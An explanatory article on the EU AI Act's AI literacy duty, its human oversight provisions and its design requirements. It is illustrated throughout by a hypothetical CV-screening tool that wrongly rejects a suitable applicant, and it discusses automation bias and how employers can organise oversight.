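# AI literacy duties, human oversight and system design as safeguards against AI error in the EU AI Act

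## Three places where the law tries to stop an AI error

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Its duties start in stages. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, gives 2028 as the year the Act will apply in full. Part of the delay comes from July 2026, when the legislators postponed the rules for riskier systems through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

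The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's introduction for the public. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the strictest requirements. Most systems pose little or no risk. The Commission argues that the rules are needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a particular decision, so they cannot easily tell whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage, for instance in hiring.

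Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers, either of which can be a person or an organisation. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for professional purposes. Both definitions follow *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's list of terms. A software company that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. An employer that builds its own tool for its own hiring is both. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to improve a CV is neither, because that use is personal, not professional.

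Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU product law. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes employment decisions and credit scoring. The second route has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the list's recruitment entry covers software that filters applications and screens CVs. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool as potentially high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, even where a person formally decides.

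"Error" is not among the 68 terms that Article 3 of the Act originally defined. The closest defined term is "performance", which means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. An AI error can then be understood as an output that is wrong for that purpose, such as a recommendation to reject a suitable candidate. Three kinds of duty in the Act relate to such errors.

The literacy duty in Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI for them. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Since the July 2026 amendment, organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, applies the duty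 to organisations of any size and in any sector, and to general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

The oversight duty covers only high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and the deployer must assign competent people to do so (Article 26). An overseer is a natural person assigned to monitor a system or check its outputs, with the power to override it.

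A design duty is a legal requirement on the system itself, such as accuracy, robustness, data quality or risk reduction through development. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list the faults that the high-risk requirements address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness and vulnerability to attack. This duty overlaps slightly with the oversight duty, since a screen that lets a recruiter reverse a recommendation is also a feature of the system. But the screen corrects an error only if someone uses it, while a more accurate model makes fewer errors even without oversight.

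### One wrong output among 1,000 applications

Suppose a Dutch logistics company advertises for planners and receives 1,000 applications. It has bought a screening tool that compares each CV with the job description and recommends either an interview or a rejection. The tool recommends 200 interviews and 800 rejections, and 100 of these recommendations are wrong: 20 of the people recommended for interview are unsuitable, and 80 of those recommended for rejection are suitable. These figures are invented.

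One of the 80 is an applicant who has the degree the job requires but lists it on her CV under its Portuguese name. The provider trained the tool mostly on Dutch and English CVs, so it finds no match for the degree, gives her a low score and recommends rejection.

The provider has the first chance to stop this error, before the tool goes on sale, and a design duty applies at this stage. Testing the tool on CVs with foreign qualifications reveals the error. The provider can then add training data, or change the tool so that it marks an unfamiliar degree as "unknown" instead of treating it as missing. One such correction protects applicants at every employer that buys the tool, including applicants whose CVs no human reads.

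But testing depends on the provider anticipating the kinds of people who will apply, and on test data that resembles the applications that arrive later. It also requires a right answer to test against. Whether an applicant holds a degree is a matter of fact, but whether she would make a good planner is much less so, and a tool can score well by matching past hiring decisions that were poor. Some errors will also remain after any realistic amount of testing. If the provider halved the tool's error rate, it would still make 50 wrong recommendations.

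After the tool makes its recommendations, a recruiter acting as overseer may be able to reverse them. The provider decides what appears on the recruiter's screen, while the employer chooses the recruiter and decides how much time she has and which applications she reads. The Portuguese graduate benefits only if the recruiter opens her application, notices the mistake, and has the authority to overturn the recommendation.

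The first of those conditions can fail however skilled the recruiter is. An employer that wants to save time will be tempted to have her read only the 200 applications on the interview list. She can then find at most 20 of the 100 wrong outputs, so her catch rate (the share of the system's wrong outputs that she detects and corrects) cannot exceed 20%. Reading all 1,000 applications removes that limit, but at three minutes each it takes 50 hours instead of 10, and the company presumably bought the tool to save that time.

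More intervention is not always better, because the recruiter may also reject people the tool rightly recommended or accept people it rightly turned down. The false override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. With 900 correct recommendations in the pile, even a low rate produces a fair number of new mistakes. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Johannes Walter of the ZEW economics institute in Germany said that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The researcher added that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot always see how a model reached its result.

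The literacy duty works through the decisions people make about the tool, so it has no fixed point on the path from CV to rejection. A personnel manager who knows that screening software handles unfamiliar qualifications badly might question the provider before buying. She might have the recruiter read a sample of the rejections, or refuse to let the tool send rejection emails by itself. The duty also covers the provider's staff, and a developer with the same knowledge might think to test the tool on foreign degrees.

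Each organisation controls what it teaches its own people. The safeguard depends on those people acting differently because of what they learned, and on their having the power to decide something. If the rejection emails go out automatically, a well-trained recruiter has no decision to make. The literacy duty can help this applicant only by improving one of the other two safeguards, or by changing how the company buys and sets up the tool.

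Both safeguards that rely on people are exposed to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. It produces two kinds of error. In what psychologists call an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. The recruiter opens the CV, sees the low score beside it and confirms the rejection, although the degree is on the page. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system failed to flag it. Suppose the tool attaches a "check by hand" label to CVs that it cannot process. It processed this one without difficulty but reached the wrong conclusion, so there is no label, and a recruiter who relies on the labels doesn't check the CV.

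Researchers had documented automation bias in aviation and elsewhere long before the AI Act, but it is more unusual for a statute to mention it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that mention. Article 14, the Act's oversight provision, describes the bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 14*). That description fits the recruiter who confirms a bad score, but it fits the missing label less well, because there the absence of an output misled her.

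### Which duties apply in December 2026

Only one of the three duties applies so far.

| Duty | What it covers | Applies now? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy duty | AI systems generally | Yes | 2 February 2025, with national supervision since 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight duty and design duties | High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight duty and design duties | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | No | 2 August 2028 |

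The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* explains that national market surveillance authorities supervise the literacy duty. Each member state appoints these authorities to check compliance with the Act. The Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A 2025 Commission document, summarised in the law firm Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*, gave 3 August 2026 as the start of literacy supervision. More importantly, the Commission said in its 2026 announcement that effective enforcement depends on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

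The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons. The national authorities were late, and so were the technical standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into solutions that a provider can implement. The legislators argued that keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs by more than they could justify.

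This explanation makes sense for the hiring tool, since a provider that must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy wants to know how to measure it for CV screening and what evidence an authority will accept. But the reasons concern how ready companies and authorities were. They do not show that employers can manage without the high-risk duties in the meantime, or that the literacy duty can replace them.

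Some tools will stay outside the high-risk duties for longer than the table suggests. Under Article 111, as amended by the same regulation, systems already on the market before the relevant start date come under those duties only if their design later changes significantly. The recitals apply this rule to a type and model, so one lawful sale before the start date also exempts later copies. If the provider first sold the screening tool in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design, it could still sell the tool to new private employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

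Meanwhile, the Portuguese graduate still has some legal protection, because other laws, such as data protection law, continue to apply. But the Commission considers the legislation that existed before the Act insufficient for the specific problems of AI. Under the Act, the employer must now support its recruiters' understanding of the tool. It does not yet have to assign anyone to oversee the tool, and the provider does not yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

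For at least another year, the law relies on the people who use the tool because the requirements on its design do not yet apply. This reverses the order in Article 14, where human oversight is aimed in particular at risks that persist after the other high-risk requirements have been applied. Whether these people are an adequate safeguard depends on how many of the 80 wrongful rejections reach someone who can recognise and reverse the mistake, and on how many good recommendations that person wrongly overrides. The provider could prevent many of the same rejections with one change to the tool. This raises the question of when a duty on people can replace a duty on the system.

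## Meeting the literacy duty

The new wording of the literacy duty took effect on 27 July 2026, just before national supervision and enforcement began on 2 August. For almost eighteen months before the change, providers and deployers had to follow an older version with stricter wording, but no market surveillance authority was supervising them. Much of the official advice on the duty dates from that period.

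### The old wording and the new

Both versions rely on the definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56), which the amendment did not change. It defines literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of what AI can do and what harm it can cause. The definition covers affected persons as well as providers and deployers, and what each of them needs depends partly on their rights and obligations under the Act. A job applicant is an affected person, so the definition includes her, but Article 4 does not oblige anyone to teach her because she does not use the tool on the employer's behalf.

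*What companies need to know about AI literacy* (2025), by the training company MinnaLearn, quotes the 2024 text in full. The version the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026 keeps most of that text but changes three elements.

| Element of Article 4(1) | 2024 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Same |
| What they must do | "take measures" | Same |
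| Aim of the measures | To "ensure" a "sufficient level of AI literacy" | To "support the development of AI literacy" |
| Effort | "to their best extent" | No equivalent |
| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | Same |
| What to take into account | These people's knowledge, experience, education and training, and the context of use | Same |
| Whom to consider | The people on whom the organisation will use the system | Same |
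| Guaranteed level | Not mentioned | None required for any individual |

Article 4 also has two new paragraphs. The Commission and the member states must help organisations meet the duty, especially small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

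### From near-repeal to a softer duty

In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending companies' legal obligation to ensure AI literacy, as the law firm William Fry noted in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). The Commission and the member states would instead have had to "encourage" providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

The Commission complained mainly that the existing duty was vague. It called the duty "unspecified" and told the Council of the EU in a slide presentation that it "causes concerns due to vagueness". The complaint has some merit, because a bakery with four employees and a chatbot cannot tell from the words "a sufficient level" whether an hour of training is enough. But vagueness can also be a reason for better guidance, which the Commission was already publishing.

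The evidence on the cost of the literacy duty is hard to judge. The Commission estimated that its proposed AI amendments would together save €297 million to €433 million, but this figure does not isolate the cost of the literacy duty. The Commission carried out no impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as technical.

The European Commission gave assurances that deployers of high-risk systems would keep their training obligations. But the same proposal postponed the rules for listed uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, according to the Commission's FAQ. Until those rules started, an employer with a CV-screening tool would have had no training duty under the Act.

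The Council's presidency initially followed the Commission and kept the verb "encourage" in a compromise text of 12 February 2026. It argued that a general duty was ineffective because no single solution suits every provider and deployer. It also added the Board's recommendations and stressed that training requirements elsewhere in the Act, such as the one for overseers in Article 26, would remain. The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

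According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, members wanted to keep a legal duty to take steps that help improve staff AI literacy. They also wanted the Commission and the member states to support literacy in the wider population and to help SMEs comply, for example through public-private partnerships. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

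The final text keeps a duty on companies, as Parliament wanted, but makes it less demanding. In recital 8, the European Parliament and Council called the development of literacy "crucial" for informed decisions about deploying AI. They justified softening the duty by saying that stringent obligations would not suit every type of provider and deployer and would burden smaller enterprises in particular. They added that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". Most of this reasoning comes almost word for word from the presidency's text, where it supported removing the duty. The softer duty therefore looks more like a political compromise than a response to new evidence.

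### How much changed

An organisation once had to "ensure" literacy and now has to "support" its development. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old duty included the phrase "to their best extent" and so required effort rather than a result. The Commission also interpreted it leniently. Its *AI Literacy - Questions & Answers* (2025) explained that the AI Office, the Commission department that helps to implement the Act, would not impose strict requirements. Employers did not have to measure what their staff knew or obtain a certificate.

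In recital 8, the legislators described the old Article 4 as an obligation "to ensure AI literacy" and left out the words "to their best extent". This made the old law look stricter than it was.

KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German platform for AI courses, welcomes the change as a pragmatic recalibration. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* counts it among the "significant changes", partly because it gives the Commission and the member states a larger role. Both descriptions are defensible, since the effect depends on how much an organisation was already doing.

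Almost nothing changed for a company that trained its staff properly. In 2025 the Commission said that an organisation should, at a minimum, ensure a general understanding of AI, consider its role as provider or deployer, consider the risks of its particular systems, and base its measures on that analysis. Bundesnetzagentur has updated its guidance to the new wording. It still lists the first three steps and also expects organisations to keep up with new developments.

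The difference matters more when a company has done too little. Suppose a large employer could easily pay for a half-day session on its screening tool, but instead shows its recruiters a ten-minute video about chatbots. Under the old wording, an authority could have argued that the recruiters knew too little and that the employer had not done its best. Now the employer can reply that the video at least slightly supports the development of literacy, and that the law doesn't require any particular level. The authority can still argue that the employer ignored the hiring context and the applicants, which both versions of Article 4 require it to consider. Under the new wording, this is probably the stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on how much any recruiter knows.

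### The steps in order

Article 4 prescribes no procedure, so an organisation has to design its own. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which coordinates the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands, recommends four steps: identification, goal setting, implementation and evaluation. It introduced them in *Aan de slag met AI-geletterdheid* ("Get started with AI literacy") in February 2025 and explained them further in *Building AI literacy* (2025). Both guides predate the amendment but remain useful because the factors an organisation must take into account have not changed. However, they are only advice, and in places they go further than the law.

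The Dutch authority suggests that organisations list their AI systems, starting from the register of data processing that many already keep under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For each system, they record its purpose, degree of autonomy and possible effects on people. They then note who works with the system and what those people already know, perhaps using a survey as a baseline. The list should include people who are not employees. The Commission gives contractors and service providers as examples, so an agency recruiter who uses the company's screening tool belongs on it.

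**Literacy aims should depend on staff roles and the people affected.** In one of the Dutch examples, a university uses a profiling assessment to admit students to a prestigious programme. The personnel staff who work with it must understand its risks and how to use it correctly, because the result can have serious consequences for applicants. A lecturer who prepares teaching material with generative AI needs to know that the output may be biased or false. Colleagues who use neither system only need to know that the university uses them, and why.

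The Commission says that employees who write advertising text with ChatGPT should know about specific risks such as hallucination, meaning false output that sounds plausible. Employees who use AI to screen job applicants need to know more, because a mistake can keep someone from getting a job.

The Commission warned in 2025 that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". It accepted that someone with a degree or experience in AI development would normally already count as literate, depending on the system. The German regulator recommends training in stages, from the basics of data and AI, through the organisation's own systems, to the needs of each role. The Dutch authority also wants board members to understand AI well enough to set a budget for literacy, and it proposes specialised training for staff who buy AI systems. These staff are easy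 to overlook, but their choices affect which AI errors the organisation is exposed to.

Organisations can take ideas from the European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*, which contains more than 40 examples of courses, workshops and other initiatives. The Commission collected them under the old wording of Article 4 and cautioned that copying a practice does not create a presumption of compliance. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet published the examples that the new Article 4 requires.

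The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the type, content and length of each measure and who took part. The law requires no certificate, external course or AI officer. But the regulator points out that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, and records are then the organisation's main evidence. National law sets the penalties for breaching Article 4.

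**Evaluate.** The Dutch authority suggests evaluating progress through audits, regular reports to management or a yearly staff survey. Organisations also need to repeat training when the system or its use changes. They seem to neglect evaluation. When the authority asked for input in April 2025, only a small share of respondents monitored the progress of AI literacy, even though the authority assumed that many of them were ahead of other organisations.

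### Two programmes for the hiring tool

The logistics company that screens 1,000 applications could easily run an inadequate programme that looks complete. All 300 employees watch the same 40-minute introduction to chatbots, copyright and passwords, and the company files the attendance list. The recruiter receives the screening tool's manual by email and ticks a box to confirm that she has read it. The personnel manager, who decided to let the tool send rejection emails automatically, does nothing beyond the introduction.

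After the programme, everyone knows a little more about AI, but they haven't learned that the tool handles unfamiliar qualifications badly. The programme doesn't cover hiring or the people who apply.

An adequate programme need not cost more. Most of the 300 employees could receive a short note about which AI tools the company uses and why, with advice on chatbots for those who use them. The company could then spend its training time on the few people whose decisions affect applicants.

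The recruiter and her agency colleague might spend two hours with past applications, including some with foreign degrees, career breaks and unusual layouts. They read each CV, compare it with the tool's recommendation and discuss the mistakes. They also learn that a missing "check by hand" label only means the tool processed the file, and whom to tell when they suspect an error. The personnel manager needs a different session, about what to ask the provider, such as which languages it tested and how many suitable applicants the tool rejects. She should also learn what the company loses if recruiters read only the interview list.

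The company records the sessions, including the examples it used, and repeats them when the provider updates the tool or when the company starts hiring for another kind of job.

The provider also needs a programme. The Dutch authority notes that a developer may have strong technical skills but limited awareness of ethical implications. The provider's developers should learn how applicants' backgrounds differ from the training data, and its sales staff should be able to explain the tool's known weaknesses to buyers.

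### No test of whether staff catch more errors

The second programme would probably give the Portuguese graduate a better chance, but Article 4 does not require the company to check whether it does. The company complies by taking suitable measures, and doesn't have to show that the recruiter now catches a larger share of wrong recommendations or that she overturns few correct ones.

This is partly because the definition of literacy concerns informed deployment and awareness. A recruiter can know that the tool makes mistakes and still overlook a particular one. If she reads only the interview list, she will never see most of the mistakes, however well trained she is. Training the personnel manager could help more, but only if the manager then changes what the recruiter reads.

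The Dutch authority comes closest to asking for results, since it recommends reviewing whether measures work and analysing the remaining risk. But its worked example is a yearly survey of employees, and recruiters may report feeling more capable without catching more errors.

A direct test would be fairly simple for a hiring tool. The company could have the recruiter review 100 past applications, including 20 with recommendations it knows to be wrong, without telling her which those are. After the training, she would review a fresh set with the same mix. At three minutes per application, the two rounds would take her ten hours. The company would then know how many errors she caught before and after the training, and how many correct recommendations she overturned.

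The legislators had good reason not to demand this of everyone. Many uses of AI have no right answers against which to count errors, such as when a marketing assistant asks a chatbot for ten slogans. A compulsory test would also add to the burden on small companies, which the amendment was supposed to reduce.

Still, the missing test limits what a regulator can conclude from training records. Two employers could have identical records even if one's recruiter catches 5% of the tool's errors and the other's catches 60%, and that difference alone would not put either employer in breach of Article 4. A legislator would need separate evidence that literacy training reduces errors before accepting it in place of a requirement on the tool.

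## Setting up human oversight of a high-risk system

An employer can meet the literacy duty without knowing whether its recruiters catch more errors. The oversight duty is stricter, at least as written, because Article 14(1) requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can "effectively" oversee during use. This gives a regulator a result to look for. For hiring tools, providers and employers have about a year left to work out what the duty involves.

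### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) concerns the product, including its "human-machine interface tools", which for a screening tool means mainly the recruiter's screen. If the screen shows a score and a recommendation but doesn't let the recruiter open the CV, the provider has probably breached Article 14 before any employer has appointed an overseer.

Article 14 is therefore partly a duty about system design. It is in the same section of the Act as the requirements on accuracy and data quality, and a regulator can inspect the screen without watching anyone work. But unlike those requirements, it helps the Portuguese graduate only if someone notices the mistake.

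The Act doesn't define "effective". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do this:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- **Error detection:** a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
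- **Synergy:** a person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, ideally so that person and system together do better than either would alone.

Handover would not help the Portuguese graduate, because the tool that misjudged her CV was working normally. Error detection depends on how often the recruiter catches the tool's mistakes. Synergy also requires that the recruiter rarely override the tool when it is right. Article 14 does not specify which of the three a provider must make possible.

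Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employer assessing executives with a tool designed for screening engineers. A provider could also foresee that a busy employer will read only the interview list.

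Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that blocks a rejection until someone has opened the CV, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how many applications a recruiter reviews in an hour. The provider may use "either one or both" types, but it can't leave everything to the deployer, because paragraphs 1 and 4 still apply to the system it delivers.

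Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system, as delivered, must enable an overseer to do.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows which languages the provider tested, and notices when the tool rejects unusually many foreign graduates |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a low score may stop her from reading a CV properly |
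| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that the score measures similarity to the job description, not future performance |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She invites the Portuguese graduate despite the recommendation |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | She pauses the tool before it sends any rejection emails |

The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", so a CV screener doesn't need the emergency controls of an insulin pump. Paragraph 5 adds a two-person check only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't apply to hiring tools like this one.

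### The person the employer must find

A well-designed interface still needs a competent person using it. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (European Commission's *Article 26*). The Act doesn't define these four terms. For the hiring tool, a sensible reading is that the recruiter can judge a planner's CV (competence), has learned how the tool fails (training), can reverse a recommendation without asking permission (authority), and has enough time and someone to call when the tool behaves oddly (support).

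The competence requirement in Article 26(2) is stricter than the literacy duty in Article 4. Even if a short video is enough for Article 4, recruiters who still can't recognise a typical mistake by the screening tool lack the necessary competence, and their employer would breach Article 26(2).

An overseer with competence and authority may still work carelessly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research that lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (not being exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job well. Article 26(2) clearly covers power and knowledge, but it covers tiredness and motivation only if the "support" it requires includes reasonable working conditions.

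### Who is responsible for automation bias

If the recruiter relies too much on the tool, she does so in the employer's office and under the employer's deadlines, but the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias.

They attribute the division to European product safety law, which focuses on the product's supplier. Proposals made during the negotiations would have shifted a significant part of oversight to users and deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 doesn't reflect those proposals.

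Psychologists have linked automation bias to the overseer's tiredness, conscientiousness and training, and to whether she is accountable for the outcome. Workload, task complexity, the social environment and the way the interface presents information also affect it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the employer decides how many recruiters to hire, how to train them and how many applications each must review in an afternoon.

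A provider might therefore do no more than add a sentence to the manual warning that users tend to trust automated recommendations too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will reduce awareness to this kind of notice. The recruiter would count as aware of the bias because she had once read about it, but she might still confirm the same wrong rejections as before.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should instead require measures that make the bias less likely. Their main legal argument is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that this standard becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether awareness measures work. They also read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 to mean that the "necessary" training and support include making overseers aware of the bias, insofar as the deployer controls its causes.

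The difficulty is that Article 14(4)(b) refers to enabling people "to remain aware" of automation bias, not to reducing it. A lighter workload may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves criticise the Act for limiting the measures to awareness. They suggest that the wording may be cautious because researchers know little about the bias's causes and remedies in high-risk uses. A court could reasonably conclude that if legislators had wanted the measures to reduce the bias, they would have said so.

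Even so, a printed notice is unlikely to be enough. The list in paragraph 4 exists "for the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs, including the requirement of effective oversight. A provider that relies on one sentence in a manual would struggle to explain how that sentence serves this purpose. Proving that the bias affected a particular decision would be a separate problem for a regulator.

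The instructions for use could partly close the gap between provider and deployer. A provider could write, for example, that a recruiter should review no more than 20 applications an hour, and Article 26(1) requires the employer to use the system in accordance with its instructions. Article 26(3) leaves the employer free to organise its own staff, but for the purpose of implementing the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. However, a company that sells a tool to save time has little reason to tell its customers to slow down.

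**Measures against automation bias can also cause too many overrides.** A provider worried about its liability might attach a warning of doubt to every recommendation. The recruiter might then distrust the tool even when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions. In the hiring example, a suitable applicant could miss out on an interview that the tool had correctly recommended.

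Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this could amount to a choice to tolerate human error as long as decisions don't shift to machines. That choice may be defensible, but it doesn't help the applicant who loses her interview to human error. They also consider a provider that anticipates mistakes in both directions and designs the system to minimise the expected harm from error. This seems the better aim for a hiring tool, although it goes further than Article 14(4)(b) requires.

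### A European standard in draft

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and ideally on human-AI interaction in general, which would require providers to keep their knowledge up to date. The most rigorous approach would be to test every oversight arrangement for the bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would accept the cost. They suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists.

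The German standards body published a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). It is unclear whether the draft has since been approved.

The table of contents from DIN lists testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it, which suggests that the drafters want more than a printed warning. Other headings cover overload, the review of oversight assignments, when a provider may leave measures to the deployer, and limits to the remaining risk in those cases.

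But according to DIN, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. An employer that only buys a screening tool is therefore not its main audience. The standard will affect the recruiter's workload mostly through the measures that providers specify, so it is unlikely to remove the mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier describe.

The procedure may also delay improvements. In October 2025 the European standards organisations announced an exceptional, temporary measure to speed up their AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If they use this measure here, they might publish the section on bias testing even if a psychologist had pointed out a flaw in it.

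Companies using older guidance should check which part of the standard it refers to. The oversight guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency for AI, refers readers to Part 1, which was then supposed to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 1 now covers only logging, as the title of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. The guide is not legally binding, but it remains useful because the text of Article 14 that it explains hasn't changed.

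### Oversight for the hiring tool, step by step

The logistics company that expects 1,000 applications can set up oversight without waiting for the standard. AESIA's guide covers high-risk systems in general. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to develop 488 questions for providers of recruitment tools, and many of the oversight questions are also useful to employers. Gaube and colleagues include a completed oversight plan for an AI system that scores recorded job interviews.

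"Check the AI" is too vague an instruction. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities. In this case, the recruiter could check whether the tool read each CV correctly and whether its recommendation follows from the requirements of the job.

The company must also decide when she answers them. Punzi and colleagues ask whether oversight takes place after each critical step or only at the end. A typical tool extracts facts from the CV, compares them with the job description, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist. The Portuguese degree is lost during the comparison, so a recruiter who sees only the shortlist will not know about it.

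**The information on the screen.** According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer must have access to the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. A score of 31 out of 100 gives the recruiter almost no cues. The screen should show the CV next to the facts that the tool extracted from it, including a line such as "no matching degree found". If the CV lists a matching degree, she can then see the contradiction.

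The recruiter also needs to know where the tool is likely to fail. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether their instructions explain what to do with a CV from someone in a group they haven't tested the system on. They also warn that an explanation may be unreliable if another company's general-purpose AI model generated it. A provider that builds its tool on such a model may not even receive the information it needs to describe the tool's weaknesses. The employer should ask about this before buying, since the recruiter can't make up for the missing information later.

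**The time for each application.** In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't establish which approach catches the most mistakes.

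AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It advises against relying on reviewing actions afterwards, because the harm may be difficult to reverse. For the hiring tool, this means a person looks at all 1,000 applications before any rejection goes out.

But the recruiter doesn't have to review every application in the same depth. Suppose the tool marks 120 of the 800 rejections for closer review because the score is near the cut-off or the layout is unusual. The recruiter spends three minutes on each of these and each of the 200 interview recommendations, which takes 16 hours. She spends one minute on each of the other 680 rejections, only comparing the extracted facts with the CV. The total is a little over 27 hours, compared with 50 for reading every application in full.

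The Portuguese graduate is among the 680 because the tool detected nothing unusual in her CV. Her chance depends on whether one minute is enough to spot the missing degree, and the company shouldn't assume that it is.

The recruiter should have the authority to move an applicant to the interview list without her manager's approval. The personnel manager must also switch off the automatic rejection emails. If the recruiter stops the tool halfway through, the company needs a rule for the applications it has already processed, as Punzi and colleagues point out. The simplest rule is to hold them all until someone knows what went wrong.

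Productivity targets can undermine this authority, and Gaube and colleagues warn against those that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If the company judges the recruiter by how many applications she clears in a day, the time she spends on each override counts against her. The company should also name one person responsible for each application. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

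**Escalation.** A recruiter who corrects one wrong rejection may not notice that the tool treats a whole group of applicants badly. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers. In their hiring example, a hiring manager considers individual applicants, a technician monitors results across groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. A medium-sized logistics company may not have separate staff for each layer, but it can still assign the three tasks.

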